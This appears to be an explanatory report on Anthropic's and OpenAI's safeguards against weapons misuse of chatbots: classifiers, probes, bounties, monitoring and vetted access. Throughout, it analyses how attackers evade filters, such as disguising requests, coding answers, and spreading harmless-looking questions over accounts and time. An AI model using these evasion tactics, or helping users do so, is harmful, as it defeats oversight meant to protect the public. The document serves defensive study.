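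The rules are too short to train a classifier directly, so Anthropic has a model turn them into examples. A helpful-only model writes questions across all the categories, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. The researchers create more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and by applying known jailbreaks. They also prompt a helpful-only model to invent new attacks. To reduce false positives, they add a lot of ordinary, harmless text, which they collected from contractors rather than from customers' conversations. If Anthropic learns of a new kind of threat, it can change the rules and generate new examples the same way.

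The next step is to train two classifiers, both language models adapted to this task. The input classifier checks what the user types. It learns to block dangerous questions and attempts to set up a code that would make the answer unreadable to anyone who had not seen the question. The output classifier checks what the model writes, without access to the question.

Users expect to see an answer appear as the model writes it, so the output classifier cannot wait for the end. At every token (the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step), the classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate rises above a cut-off, the system stops the answer. In training, the researchers penalise wrong estimates at every point in each example. They base the penalty on the classifier's current estimate at first, then gradually shift to the highest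 estimate it has made so far. The highest estimate matches how the filter works in use, because a single estimate above the cut-off ends the answer.

The software around the classifiers has to work too. Sharma and colleagues received one report of an apparent universal jailbreak that was actually caused by a programming error. The classifiers had worked correctly, but the error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged the answer.

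### What the first version cost

The published system increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 percent and raised the share of conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues measured refusals on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so the increase amounts to about 19 conversations.

That system covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the same improved method to the broader CBRN rules, it refused about 1.74 percent of traffic. An earlier prototype, which had withstood an estimated 3,000 hours or more of red-teaming, refused about 44 percent. No company could sell a chatbot that refused so many requests, so the 2025 paper's best evidence of robustness comes from a system that was too restrictive to deploy. The successor refused far fewer requests and did better on the automated tests, but human attackers had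 not had a chance to adapt to it.

Some of this tension comes from the method itself. Larger classifiers and classifiers trained on more data caught more attacks at the same false positive rate. A developer can therefore increase protection by using more computing, but running the classifier takes additional computing on every exchange.

### The filters on Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran automated checks on the filters it planned to use. A question counted as blocked if the filters stopped either the prompt or the model's answer.

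| Test material | Blocked |
|---|---|
| WMDP, a public set of questions related to weapons of mass destruction | 64.6% |
| VCT, a test of practical virology knowledge | 72.3% |
| Prompts from Anthropic's own biology uplift trial | 100% |
| Known jailbreak methods applied to 25 harmful biology questions | 99.7% |

The first two figures look poor for a safeguard against catastrophe, but Anthropic did not expect them to reach 100. Both tests were written to avoid publishing a list of dangerous questions, so WMDP uses questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge, and VCT leaves out some clearly hazardous material. Neither contains the questions that bear most directly on Anthropic's threat model. Many of the remaining questions are ones a virologist might ask in routine work, and a filter that blocked them all would also block ordinary virology.

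For the same reason, the two figures are only weak evidence in the filters' favour. Without knowing which questions were legitimate, a reader can't tell whether the filters blocked the right two-thirds. The figures mainly show that the filters covered a broad range of biology.

The 99.7 percent figure is more informative because Anthropic wanted to block every question in that test. Roughly 30 of about 10,000 examples got through. However, the examples were all variations on 25 questions and used jailbreak methods that Anthropic already knew about. The result shows that the filters could stop a novice who copies an old trick from the internet, which is much of what "no easy ways" requires, but it is much weaker evidence that they could stop an attacker who invents a new one.

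Another gap was in the subject matter the classifiers covered. Anthropic's capability threshold covered all four kinds of CBRN weapon, but Anthropic disclosed in a footnote that the classifiers on Opus 4 initially dealt only with biological weapons, and that it was considering adding others. A consumer who asked the model about chemical weapons during that period faced its trained refusals but no classifier of this kind. Some of the best-known evidence for the classifiers, the 95 percent block rate and the later public red-teaming challenge, concerned chemical weapons. That evidence supports the method, but it does not show how Opus 4 was protected against customers' questions about chemical weapons in May 2025.

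### Judging the answer together with the question

In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic described a redesign in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They had found two weaknesses in the older arrangement. Attackers could disguise a request well enough to get it past the input classifier. They could also get answers that looked harmless to the output classifier, which did not receive the question. These attacks tended to make the model's answers worse, by widely varying amounts, but the researchers expected attackers to find versions that reduced answer quality less.

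Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the question. It first checks the prompt alone, as before, then checks each new batch of tokens in the context of the whole conversation as the model writes. A disguised request often becomes recognisable once the model starts to answer it, and a coded answer is easier to recognise alongside the request for the code. The team did not need a new training method, because the existing input classifier worked well in the new role. But that classifier was larger than the old output classifier, so using it on every answer increased the computation required by about 50 percent.

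To reduce computation, the team put a lighter classifier in front. It checks all traffic and sends whatever looks suspicious to a stronger second stage, which decides whether to block it. A false alarm at the first stage uses only a little computing time and the user never notices, so the researchers could set that stage to flag traffic very readily. It sent about 10 percent of traffic to the second stage.

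Suppose the stronger classifier uses one unit of compute per exchange. The first-stage classifier uses about a third of a unit and runs on every exchange, while the stronger one runs on only a tenth of them, which adds about 0.1 units per exchange on average. The total is about 0.43 units instead of 1. With a newer base model and more efficient software, overall compute fell to less than a fifth of what the single exchange classifier had needed. In the two-stage arrangement, the first stage accounts for about 77 percent of the compute, so any further saving had to come from there.

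### Linear probes

The team found that saving inside the main model. At each token, a language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its many layers. They represent what the model has worked out about the text so far. A linear probe is a very simple detector that uses these numbers directly, so the system does not need a second language model to process the same text again:

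$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations from all layers at token $t$. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight from the list $W$, then sums the results and a constant $b$. The function $\sigma$ converts this total, which can be any number, into a probability $p_t$ that the exchange is harmful. A total of 0 gives 50 percent, 4 gives about 98 percent and −4 gives about 2 percent.

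Cunningham and colleagues use Google's Gemma 3 models to illustrate how little computation a probe adds. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier, with 4 billion parameters, takes about 8 billion operations, roughly 20,000 times as many.

Training it took some care. A single stray token can produce a high total, so during training the researchers averaged the totals over 16 consecutive tokens, and the probe had to find harm consistently before the score rose. The training labels caused another difficulty, because each label applies to a whole exchange. Two exchanges may begin with the same innocent sentences, after which only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50 percent throughout the shared opening, although nothing in it is harmful yet. The team therefore weighted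 each token's contribution to the training penalty:

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

In this formula, $\bar z_t$ is the averaged total at token $t$, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weighting favours high totals. Here $\tau$ was 1, so a token with a total of 4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a total of −4. The probe therefore incurs almost no penalty for rating the innocent opening of a harmful exchange as harmless. The penalty for confidently reporting harm in an innocent exchange is severe, as it should be, because in use that one mistake would cut off the answer.

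On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe let through about 1.4 percent of attacks, nearly as few as the stronger of the two separate classifiers. It also flagged more harmless scientific questions. Combining the probe with the stronger classifier worked best because they tended to make different mistakes. The two classifiers were more likely to fail on the same exchanges, so combining them helped less. The researchers chose each combination's weights on the same data they used for the test, which makes the results look slightly better than they should, though equal weights did nearly as well.

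In the final system, a probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5 percent of them to the stronger classifier. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe 55 percent and the classifier 45 percent. The whole system needs about a fortieth of the computing that the single exchange classifier did.

The team ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025, as a trial alongside the live service, and it flagged 0.05 percent of queries. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused 0.073 percent, so the like-for-like reduction is about a third. The 0.38 percent refusal rate from 2025 is not comparable, because it comes from a system with different rules, measured on different traffic. The redesign's biggest gain was a reduction in computation.

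### How far the red-team counts go

The researchers also had outsiders attack all four designs for maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign. The attackers had eight target questions. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that got answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. Because some designs received more attention than others, the researchers compared vulnerabilities per query.

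| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Rate per million | Plausible range per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 19 | 10 to 32 |
| Single exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 9 | 1 to 32 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 9 | 3 to 21 |
| Probe plus classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5 | 0.1 to 28 |

The counts and the numbers of queries come from Cunningham and colleagues. The ranges are standard 95 percent intervals for counts of rare events. They overlap heavily because 2 or 5 discoveries are too few to estimate a rate precisely.

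The new exchange classifier's observed vulnerability rate is about half the older design's, but if the two were equally vulnerable, chance would produce a split at least this favourable to the new one about a quarter of the time. The data are compatible with a rate anywhere from about a twentieth of the older design's to about twice it. For the two-stage version, the corresponding chance is about 11 percent. The three newer designs together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and chance would produce a result that good between 4 and 5 percent of the time. The redesign as a whole therefore probably helped, though the counts don't establish by how much or which part was responsible.

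Even these calculations are generous, because they treat every query as an independent try. One skilled attacker may have made several of the discoveries, and a thousand queries from beginners may reveal less than ten from an expert. The researchers also changed the conditions for the last two designs by replacing half of the target questions, giving participants practice questions with marking guides, and paying more for attacks that worked on everything. These changes should have made the attackers more effective, so those two designs may be somewhat better than the comparison suggests.

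The researchers also counted complete successes, in which one attack got all eight answers at half detail or better. They recorded four against the older design, after an average of 27 hours' work by the attackers' own estimate, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. Nobody in the reward scheme achieved one against the two-stage version, but expert red-teamers outside the scheme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. For the final system, the team reports no complete success in about 1,700 hours of attempts. The jailbreaks found for the two-stage version are a good reason to read this result as showing only that these particular testers did not succeed.

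### OpenAI's monitors

OpenAI's biology filters also had two tiers in 2025. The GPT-5 system card, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, describes the first tier as a fast classifier that determines whether an exchange is about biology. Only exchanges about biology go to the second tier, a slower check that uses more compute.

Anthropic's first stage screens for attempts to get round the safeguards, whereas OpenAI's sorted exchanges by subject. Sorting by subject is simpler, and it sends ordinary biology questions to the more careful second stage even if nothing about them looks suspicious. Its likely weakness is that the second stage would never examine a question whose subject the first stage failed to detect. A first stage that screens for jailbreaks might miss a plainly worded question because it doesn't look like an attack.

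OpenAI describes successive layers of safeguards for Astra: trained refusals, system-level monitors, and later detection on stored conversations so that the company can disrupt misuse. The biological, chemical and cyber safeguards share much of this design. The company also collects safety signals from across a user's conversations and supplies them to the model. It tested this feature on conversations about self-harm and violence, where a single message may not reveal what the person intends. Another monitor follows Astra's chain of thought and actions in real time to catch the model acting against its instructions, which is a different danger from a consumer seeking weapons help.

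Like Anthropic, OpenAI assumes that an attacker needs sustained help, so it worries less about a single answer that slips past one layer. In its generally available products, it relies on refusals, blocks and bans to create "meaningful friction". This is a fairly modest aim, close to Anthropic's "significant obstacles" and Karnofsky's "no easy ways", and it is not enough to promise that determined actors will reliably fail.

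### Many flags, few attackers

Real attempts to build a weapon are presumably very rare, which limits what a developer can conclude from a flag. Suppose people have 100 million exchanges with a model, the filters flag 0.05 percent of them, and one exchange in 10 million is a real attempt to get weapons help. Only the flag rate comes from a real system, and the other figures are illustrative. The filters would produce 50,000 flags, and even if they caught all 10 real attempts, only 1 flag in 5,000 would be for a real attempt.

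A better classifier would improve the ratio, but a single flag would still not be convincing. If the filters flagged a tenth as many exchanges and still caught as many real cases, 1 flag in 500 would be real. For half of the flags to be real, the filters could flag only 20 exchanges in 100 million.

The other 49,990 flags would not all be false positives. Some people ask forbidden questions out of curiosity, and a filter that blocks them is working as intended. But many of the flags would come from legitimate users, and the burden would fall unevenly. If all the flags in the example came from the 1 percent of exchanges that dealt with biology, the filters would interrupt 1 in 20 of those exchanges and none of the others. An average refusal rate that looks negligible to the company can therefore still frustrate the scientists who would benefit most from the product, which is one reason Anthropic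 offers exemptions to customers it has vetted.

The right response to a flag depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Stopping one answer does little harm to an innocent person, so a developer can reasonably do it on weak evidence and without human review. Closing an account or calling the police on the same evidence would be indefensible, since nearly everyone affected would be innocent. Having people review every flag would be expensive, since 50,000 flags at five minutes each would take more than 4,000 hours.

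A series of flags from one account on related subjects is much stronger evidence of misuse than one flag from each of many accounts. Real-time filters only block or allow the current answer, so the developer has to keep records and review them later to recognise a pattern over weeks.

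## Finding and closing gaps after release

Developers expect some users to get past their filters, and the record of such defences justifies this. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) noted that people had publicly broken many new defences for language models within hours of release. Work on the equivalent problem in image recognition had made only limited progress in a decade, despite thousands of papers. Peng and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, proposed that developers put more effort into noticing new jailbreaks and blocking them quickly. A jailbreak stays useful until the developer has both noticed and blocked it, so slow detection can cancel the benefit of a fast repair.

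### Reviewing stored conversations

Real-time filters have to check every exchange while the user waits, which limits how large and slow they can be. Offline monitoring later checks conversations the developer has stored. It can be more accurate because it can use larger models and take more time, but by then the user already has the answer. In May 2025 Anthropic planned to use offline monitoring to estimate how often attackers got past the real-time filters, find new jailbreaks and measure false positives.

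In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that it had "de-emphasized" offline monitoring because it had not found it actionable enough to prioritise. One likely reason is that real attackers are rare, so reviewers may have to go through thousands of alarms to find one. But most other methods work only once somebody has reported a jailbreak or posted it where others can read it. If one person uses a jailbreak in secret, the evidence is mainly in the stored conversations. Anthropic again lists offline monitoring among the safeguards for Claude Fable 5, which it released four months after the Risk Report.

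When a review turns up an account whose user seems to be working on a weapon, the developer can close the account, adjust its filters or go to the police. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. One case, also reported by the US radio station WDBO, was a request for help making a virus more harmful. In each case Anthropic disrupted the activity and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. It also shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate.

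Closing an account has limited effect, because its owner keeps the answers already received and may be able to open another account. Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos, its most heavily protected models. The protections may have deterred attackers, or the company may have missed some attackers.

### Bounties and threat intelligence

Bug bounties pay people to report jailbreaks they might otherwise publish, sell or keep. In May 2025 Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a jailbreak, paying more if it worked on more questions and produced better answers. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists the maximum as $45,000, but its help page *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), dated 16 March, lists $35,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak. In July OpenAI (2026) doubled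 the reward to $50,000 and made the scheme a permanent private programme for GPT-5.6 and later models.

The two companies set different tests. Anthropic gives participants eight harmful biology questions and pays on a sliding scale. OpenAI's April terms called for a single prompt that got answers to all five of its questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. The company could pay smaller sums for partial success. A method that needed some adjustment for each question might therefore earn a participant less from OpenAI, but an attacker with months to work could still use it.

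Anthropic said that its reward programme might lose its effect if universal jailbreaks were worth more elsewhere than the programme pays. It therefore has threat intelligence contractors look for jailbreak sales, searching public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked credentials. By February 2026, the contractors had not found a universal jailbreak in any private space they had tried to enter, but Anthropic acknowledged that they might have failed to reach the right ones.

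Bounties can test the monitors as well as the filters. Participants attack a dedicated version of the model, so the developer knows attacks are taking place and can count how many its monitors detect. Anthropic has averaged more than 100 active participants a month since May 2025. The public learns much less, because both companies require participants to sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from describing a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed it, so outsiders cannot count the jailbreaks or measure how long they take to fix.

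Automated systems may soon do most of the searching for weaknesses. Anthropic's red-teaming system beat the best bounty entry in 23 of the 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of biological classifiers, and tied it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months. A developer with such a tool can search for new weaknesses after every repair without waiting for outside reports. The developer still needs a bounty to give outsiders who find a jailbreak first a reason to report it.

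### From one jailbreak to a thousand examples

A classifier that has learned to block one reported prompt may still miss the same trick in different words. Peng and colleagues dealt with this by generating variations, a technique they call jailbreak proliferation:

1. The developer collects at least one successful example of a new jailbreak.
2. A language model summarises how the example works and writes similar attacks aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers generated 1,000 for each strategy.
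3. The developer trains the input classifier further on these attacks, mixed with ordinary questions.
4. It resets the classifier's cut-off so that the system refuses about as many ordinary questions as before.

The researchers tried this on three language models with six published jailbreak strategies. After a single example of each strategy, the success rate of new attacks of the same kind fell by a factor of more than 240. They also tested altered versions of the strategies, to imitate attackers who adapt, and the success rate of those attacks fell by a factor of more than 15. Much of the benefit came from the generated examples. Across both kinds of attack, the average success rate was 12 percent when the classifier trained only on the original examples, and about 1.3 percent when it had the full set of variations.

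They compared this with four other ways of using the same examples. In one, a language model wrote text-matching rules. These also worked well on the original strategies but did noticeably worse on the altered versions. An attacker can get around such rules fairly easily by rewording the prompt.

Anthropic then ran a test closer to its own problem. It took about 16,000 prompts from the red-teaming of its early classifiers and divided them in half by date. It generated variations on attacks in the earlier half, trained a classifier on them and tested it on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent, about a twentyfold reduction.

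Dividing the prompts by date was sensible, because a developer has to use past attacks to stop future ones. But the people who wrote the later prompts were attacking the old system and could not adapt to the new classifier. Some of them may also have contributed to both halves, which would have made the later attacks easier to recognise. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how a developer makes its repairs may design new attacks to evade them. The twentyfold reduction shows how well retraining stops similar attacks, but attackers would probably succeed more than 0.53 percent of the time once they had time with the repaired system.

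Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another one to two hours, but deploying it could add days. The slow parts of a repair are therefore likely to be noticing the jailbreak, deciding what to do and deploying the change safely, and faster training would not speed up any of these.

This repair raised false positives on advanced biology questions from 17.9 to 21.5 percent, probably because the classifier blocked more general biology. If adding harmless training examples didn't reverse the increase, a developer who made many such repairs could end up with a filter that was hard to bypass but left the model of little use to biologists. Peng and colleagues saw only a small increase in refusals, but they measured it on everyday conversations, where specialist biology is presumably rare.

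### How often a public jailbreak is available

Anthropic's May 2025 estimate, that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available on one day in every five to ten, or less, rests on its confidence in this cycle. The share of days depends on two lengths of time:

$$\text{exposed share} = \frac{\text{exposed time}}{\text{exposed time} + \text{secure time}}$$

If the system is secure for 30 days and then exposed for 4 while the developer finds and fixes a jailbreak, it is exposed 4/34 of the time, or about 12 percent. That falls within Anthropic's range of 10 to 20 percent. The table shows how long the secure periods must last, on average, to keep the exposed share at 10 or 20 percent.

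| Exposed days per jailbreak | Secure days needed for 1 day in 5 | Secure days needed for 1 day in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 4 | 16 | 36 |
| 10 | 40 | 90 |
| 42 | 168 | 378 |

The third row corresponds to the slow end of Anthropic's quick repairs. The last row corresponds to a deeper weakness that takes six weeks to fix. The stricter end of the company's estimate allows about one such weakness a year.

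An average also doesn't show how the exposed days are spread over time. One day in ten is about 36 days a year. If those days come one at a time, a novice who needs weeks of continuous guidance keeps losing access, but a single block of 36 days might be enough for a large part of a project. A developer using the estimate as a standard would need to limit the longest exposure as well as the total.

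Anthropic revisited the estimate in its February 2026 Risk Report but did not give a measured share of time exposed. It was not aware of any publicly known universal jailbreak for its new classifiers since launching them and the bounty in May 2025. That record of about nine months is too short to establish a very low rate, although taken at face value it means zero exposure, much better than the company had predicted. If public jailbreaks appeared every 90 days on average and each took ten days to fix, the system would be exposed about 11 percent of the time, yet there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no jailbreaks in nine months.

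Anthropic reported that jailbreaks it learned of privately, through the bounty and outside red-teaming, "took longer to remediate than we had hoped". It had fixed all but the most recent, and it promised to discuss repair times again in its next Risk Report. The published estimate excludes these delays because it covers only public jailbreaks. They still matter, because a public jailbreak of similar difficulty might take just as long to fix.

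Safeguards can also fail without a jailbreak. The next Risk Report, in August 2026, disclosed an example. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the biological classifiers did not run on traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 contractors had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, or about 2,700 each. Because they were not members of the public, this was not a clear breach of a promise about consumers. But the gap lasted eleven months, far longer than any repair time in the table, and was still open when Anthropic published its February assessment.

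In February, Anthropic described regular tests that send identical prompts through its own service and through the Amazon and Google clouds to check that all three block the same content. These tests can find gaps only on the routes they cover.

### When a short opening is enough

The estimate is reassuring only if attackers need a model's help for a long time. Anthropic assumes they would need dozens of queries over weeks or months, based on advice from biosecurity specialists, who described the work as skill-intensive, prone to failure and full of bottlenecks. An adviser would be most valuable after something had gone wrong, so an attacker could not ask all the important questions at the start.

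But someone with one day of access could make dozens of queries, asking every question they could think of and saving the answers. They couldn't ask the model about problems that came up later, so the assumption depends on how much of the useful advice a novice could request in advance, and on whether they could solve later problems with other tools.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic ran a trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with an unprotected version of the model scored 63 percent on a marking scheme, compared with 25 percent for those with only the internet. Two days of access were therefore enough to improve a written plan substantially, but every participant still made critical errors, and correcting those would probably take more expertise or more help. Anthropic did not repeat the trial for Opus 4.6, the strongest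 model in the February report, and a better model might leave fewer errors to correct.

In the Active Site laboratory trial, participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture, which counts slightly against Anthropic's assumption. The evidence is weak, because people who were struggling may have consulted the models more. Nobody seems to have compared novices who have a model for one day with novices who have it throughout.

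If an attacker needs only a short opening, the exposed share is the wrong measure. In the earlier case of 30 secure days followed by 4 exposed ones, an attacker with six months would meet about five openings and never wait more than 30 days for one. Cutting the repair time from four days to two would halve the exposed share to about 6 percent but leave the number of openings almost unchanged. Even if openings came at random and only once a year on average, the attacker would have about a 39 percent chance of meeting at least one in that time. Against this attacker, the developer has to make public jailbreaks rarer, because fixing them faster adds little.

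Peng and colleagues similarly thought that relying solely on rapid response might be inadequate where a single harmful output could directly cause substantial damage. Rapid response works better when each failure does little harm, because the developer can learn from the early ones. They also raised the possibility that people may try a new jailbreak on something trivial, such as a swear word, before using it for anything dangerous. The developer could then notice the method in time, provided it was also watching for trivial misuse.

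Anthropic is less confident in its safeguards if short interactions are enough to get help with a weapon. Its argument that the filters would still reduce the risk in that case depends on how strong the filters are, not on how quickly gaps are closed.

### Jailbreaks that stay private

A private jailbreak undermines the estimate in a different way. The developer has a good chance of noticing a public jailbreak within days, but one that an attacker keeps secret works until someone else finds the same weakness or a fix for another jailbreak happens to close it. That could give the attacker the months of steady guidance that a novice needs under Anthropic's threat model.

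Anthropic called this route unlikely in 2025 but "plausible" by February 2026. In 2025 it stressed that an attacker would have to find a universal jailbreak before the bounty hunters did. By 2026 it relied more on the observation that fairly extensive red-teaming had found only a limited number of universal jailbreaks, many of which exploited overlapping weaknesses. Fixing the known jailbreaks might therefore also block some that nobody had reported.

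The overlap helps the defender, and automated red-teaming should increase this advantage by finding more of the shared weaknesses early. But an attacker with a comparable system would be more likely to find a weakness before anyone else, and would have no reason to report it for a reward.

A private sale falls between the two cases. Each additional buyer makes a leak more likely, so the most dangerous sale is probably to one customer at a high price. Threat intelligence would also be least likely to discover such a sale.

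### Help assembled from harmless-looking questions

Screening exchanges one at a time works worst when no single exchange is harmful. An attacker might ask many questions that a student or technician could also ask, then combine the answers. A classifier that judges each exchange alone is correct to allow each question. By February 2026, Anthropic had stopped claiming that it designed its classifiers to block this, and claimed only that their design would "limit the effectiveness" of such tactics.

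One response is to block a wider range of requests. Anthropic describes a safety margin around clearly harmful requests, where its classifiers also block some low-risk and even benign ones. It gave Fable 5 a larger margin than its other models. A wider margin blocks more of the pieces an attacker could use, but it also blocks them for everyone else. The attacker also needs to know which questions to ask and how the answers fit together, which a novice usually doesn't. This limits the danger from Karnofsky's attacker more than the danger from someone with training.

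The other response is to judge the questions together. The exchange classifiers already take earlier parts of the same conversation into account. To connect separate conversations, the developer needs stored records and some way of adding up weak evidence. In the simplest version, a fraction $p$ of accounts belong to attackers, and each of $n$ questions is $r$ times as likely to come from an attacker as from anyone else. The odds that an account belongs to an attacker are then:

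$$\text{odds} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times r^n$$

Suppose one account in a million belongs to an attacker, and an attacker is twice as likely as an ordinary user to ask each question. The developer can learn almost nothing from a single question. After 10 questions, the odds that the account belongs to an attacker are about 1 in 1,000, and after 20 they are about even. But if the attacker spreads those 20 questions equally over four accounts, the developer sees only five from each, and the odds for each account fall to about 1 in 31,000.

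The formula treats each question as independent evidence, so it overstates how much real questions reveal. A virology student who asks one question about a virus is likely to ask ten more related ones. A useful monitor has to find combinations of questions that are common in weapons work and rare in ordinary study, and it has few confirmed cases to learn from.

Developers are building tools for this kind of search. OpenAI collects safety signals from across a user's conversations, though it tested this practice on self-harm and violence. Anthropic aims to have a system by January 2027 that investigates patterns across many users with little or no human involvement. The company will start with cyberattacks on some of its products, so the system may not cover biological work until later. Neither approach can connect questions that an attacker has divided between companies unless those companies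 share what they find.

Privacy and data-retention rules limit all of this. A monitor can search only what the developer has kept and has permission to examine, and Anthropic described its offline monitoring as "subject to retention and privacy constraints". If a developer deleted conversations after 30 days, an attacker who spread 20 questions evenly over four months would never have more than about five on record at once. In the formula, this protects the attacker as much as splitting the questions across four accounts would.

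Keeping records for longer would help, but nearly all of them would come from innocent users, including patients and businesses with confidential work. Stored conversations can also leak. In March 2026 Anthropic finished an internal study of how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. In May it said it was undertaking a major project to improve retention for safety in "certain future models", and that it would publish its reasoning. It decided not to set a public deadline.

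## Vetted users, ordinary consumers and the routes between them

A developer can see from stored conversations what somebody asked, but often not why. A filter that reads only the question cannot distinguish a vaccine researcher from an attacker. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) notes that scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and that the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic components of snake venom.

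This is why the commitment names consumers. A developer can give the public a restricted model and give fuller access to people whose identity and purpose it has checked. This arrangement should also reduce attempts to get around the filters. Anthropic pointed out in 2025 that people whose legitimate work the classifiers would block can apply for an exemption, so they have less reason to look for a jailbreak.

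### How Anthropic and OpenAI vet

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it had a small, manual scheme for exempting approved customers from certain classifier actions only. It considered organisations it already had a relationship with, and checked that they were legitimate, had basic security measures and had complied with its usage policy. Anthropic continued to monitor approved customers' use and kept the right to turn the classifiers back on.

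Anthropic's policy required these controls to provide "equivalent levels of assurance" to the safeguards they replaced, which is hard to show. A red team can test a filter by attacking it and counting the failures, and could test vetting by submitting fraudulent applications and counting the approvals. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic described its controls and judged them sufficient without reporting such a test of vetting.

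OpenAI sets out its conditions in more detail in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an application form with contract terms attached. In September 2026 the conditions included:

- a verifiable identity, an affiliation, and authority to apply on the organisation's behalf;
- a research purpose that fits the institution's mission;
- channels for reporting misconduct, and controls on insiders such as periodic reviews of who has access, with background checks where appropriate;
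- a named person responsible for insider threats and for overseeing use of the programme;
- notice to OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse or unauthorised access.

The approved uses range from vaccine development to supervised teaching. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund, and customers must cover third-party claims that arise when someone uses their credentials in breach of the terms. This tier applies to OpenAI's mainline models. Organisations must apply separately for GPT-Rosalind, the company's most capable biology model.

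Much of this relies on the applicant's own statements, backed by contract law. A university or drug company has a lot to lose from a false declaration, but the threat of a breach-of-contract claim is unlikely to deter someone planning a mass killing. Against that person, the protection comes from OpenAI's checks on identity and affiliation and its right to demand more documents.

### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

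Anthropic now calls the public version of a model Fable and the version for vetted users Mythos. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), biologists apply for Mythos through the Life Sciences Verification Program and security teams through a separate cyber programme. The biology route took five months to reach this form.

| 2026 | What the public could use | What vetted life scientists could use |
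|---|---|---|
| June | Fable 5, with the older Opus 4.8 answering most biology and chemistry requests | Mythos access planned |
| August | Fable 5 for more health and textbook questions, with Opus 5 answering research requests | Mythos access still in preparation |
| September | Fable 5.1, with a similar division | Mythos 5.1, for a first group at US organisations |
| November | Fable 5.2, with about 40% fewer biology blocks than 5.1 in early testing | Mythos 5.2, for organisations that apply and pass vetting |

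The US government helped decide who got access. Anthropic suspended both models after the June launch. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations after the government lifted export controls and gave its approval. Anthropic also developed the life sciences programme with the government.

Fable itself should now usually answer requests about interpreting a laboratory result or understanding a symptom. In August, requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design were rerouted to Opus 5, and most biology research tasks still were in November. Anthropic says Opus 5 cannot give a malicious user as much help as Fable can. But anyone can also choose Opus 5 directly, so rerouting alone cannot satisfy the promise about consumers. Satisfying it depends on the narrower filters that block weapons-related requests on Opus 5 and on every other generally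 available model over the threshold.

Anthropic gave two reasons in June for restricting much more biology than before. It was concerned about well-resourced attackers seeking help with highly risky research, and its models had become better at real scientific work. In one gene-therapy task, Mythos-class models outperformed software built for proteins. The first reason has little to do with Karnofsky's novice, and the second applies to experts at least as much as to novices. Much of the restriction biologists met in 2026 therefore probably goes beyond what the promise about consumers and novices requires.

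The exemption is now narrower than Anthropic first planned. In June the company said that approved researchers would get the model with its biology and chemistry safeguards removed. By September, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, it was offering them safeguards designed for professional research and development, with all the model's other safeguards still in place. A stolen vetted account is less useful to the thief if it still has some biology filters.

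### Chat, developer interfaces and other people's products

A consumer can reach the same model by several routes, and the least protected one determines how easy it is to get help. In a company's own chat product, the developer controls the whole application. In 2025, Anthropic said that its real-time classifiers and access controls were also consistent in partners' environments, such as the cloud services that resell its models. It said that offline monitoring and jailbreak repairs covered all of these environments, with some technical differences. However, Anthropic did not publish its documentation of how partners' environments met the standard, citing confidentiality, so outsiders cannot see the evidence for its statement. OpenAI's biology access terms cover who may use the less restricted service and do not compare its products one by one.

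A policy of equal coverage can still fail in practice, as it did during the eleven months when Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on contractors' traffic. Anthropic had planned for some of this risk in 2025. Besides testing for consistency across products, it promised to keep an inventory of its deployed models and the safeguards on each, and to have a company officer conduct a review before it put a model on a new surface or offered fine-tuning.

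Businesses use the developer interface, or API, to build their own products, so one account may carry questions from thousands of people whom the model's developer has never dealt with. Business Today (2026) noted that Fable 5 would reach users through products such as the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. A filter can still check each exchange, but a monitor that adds up suspicious questions by account may combine many people's questions or miss one person's pattern among them.

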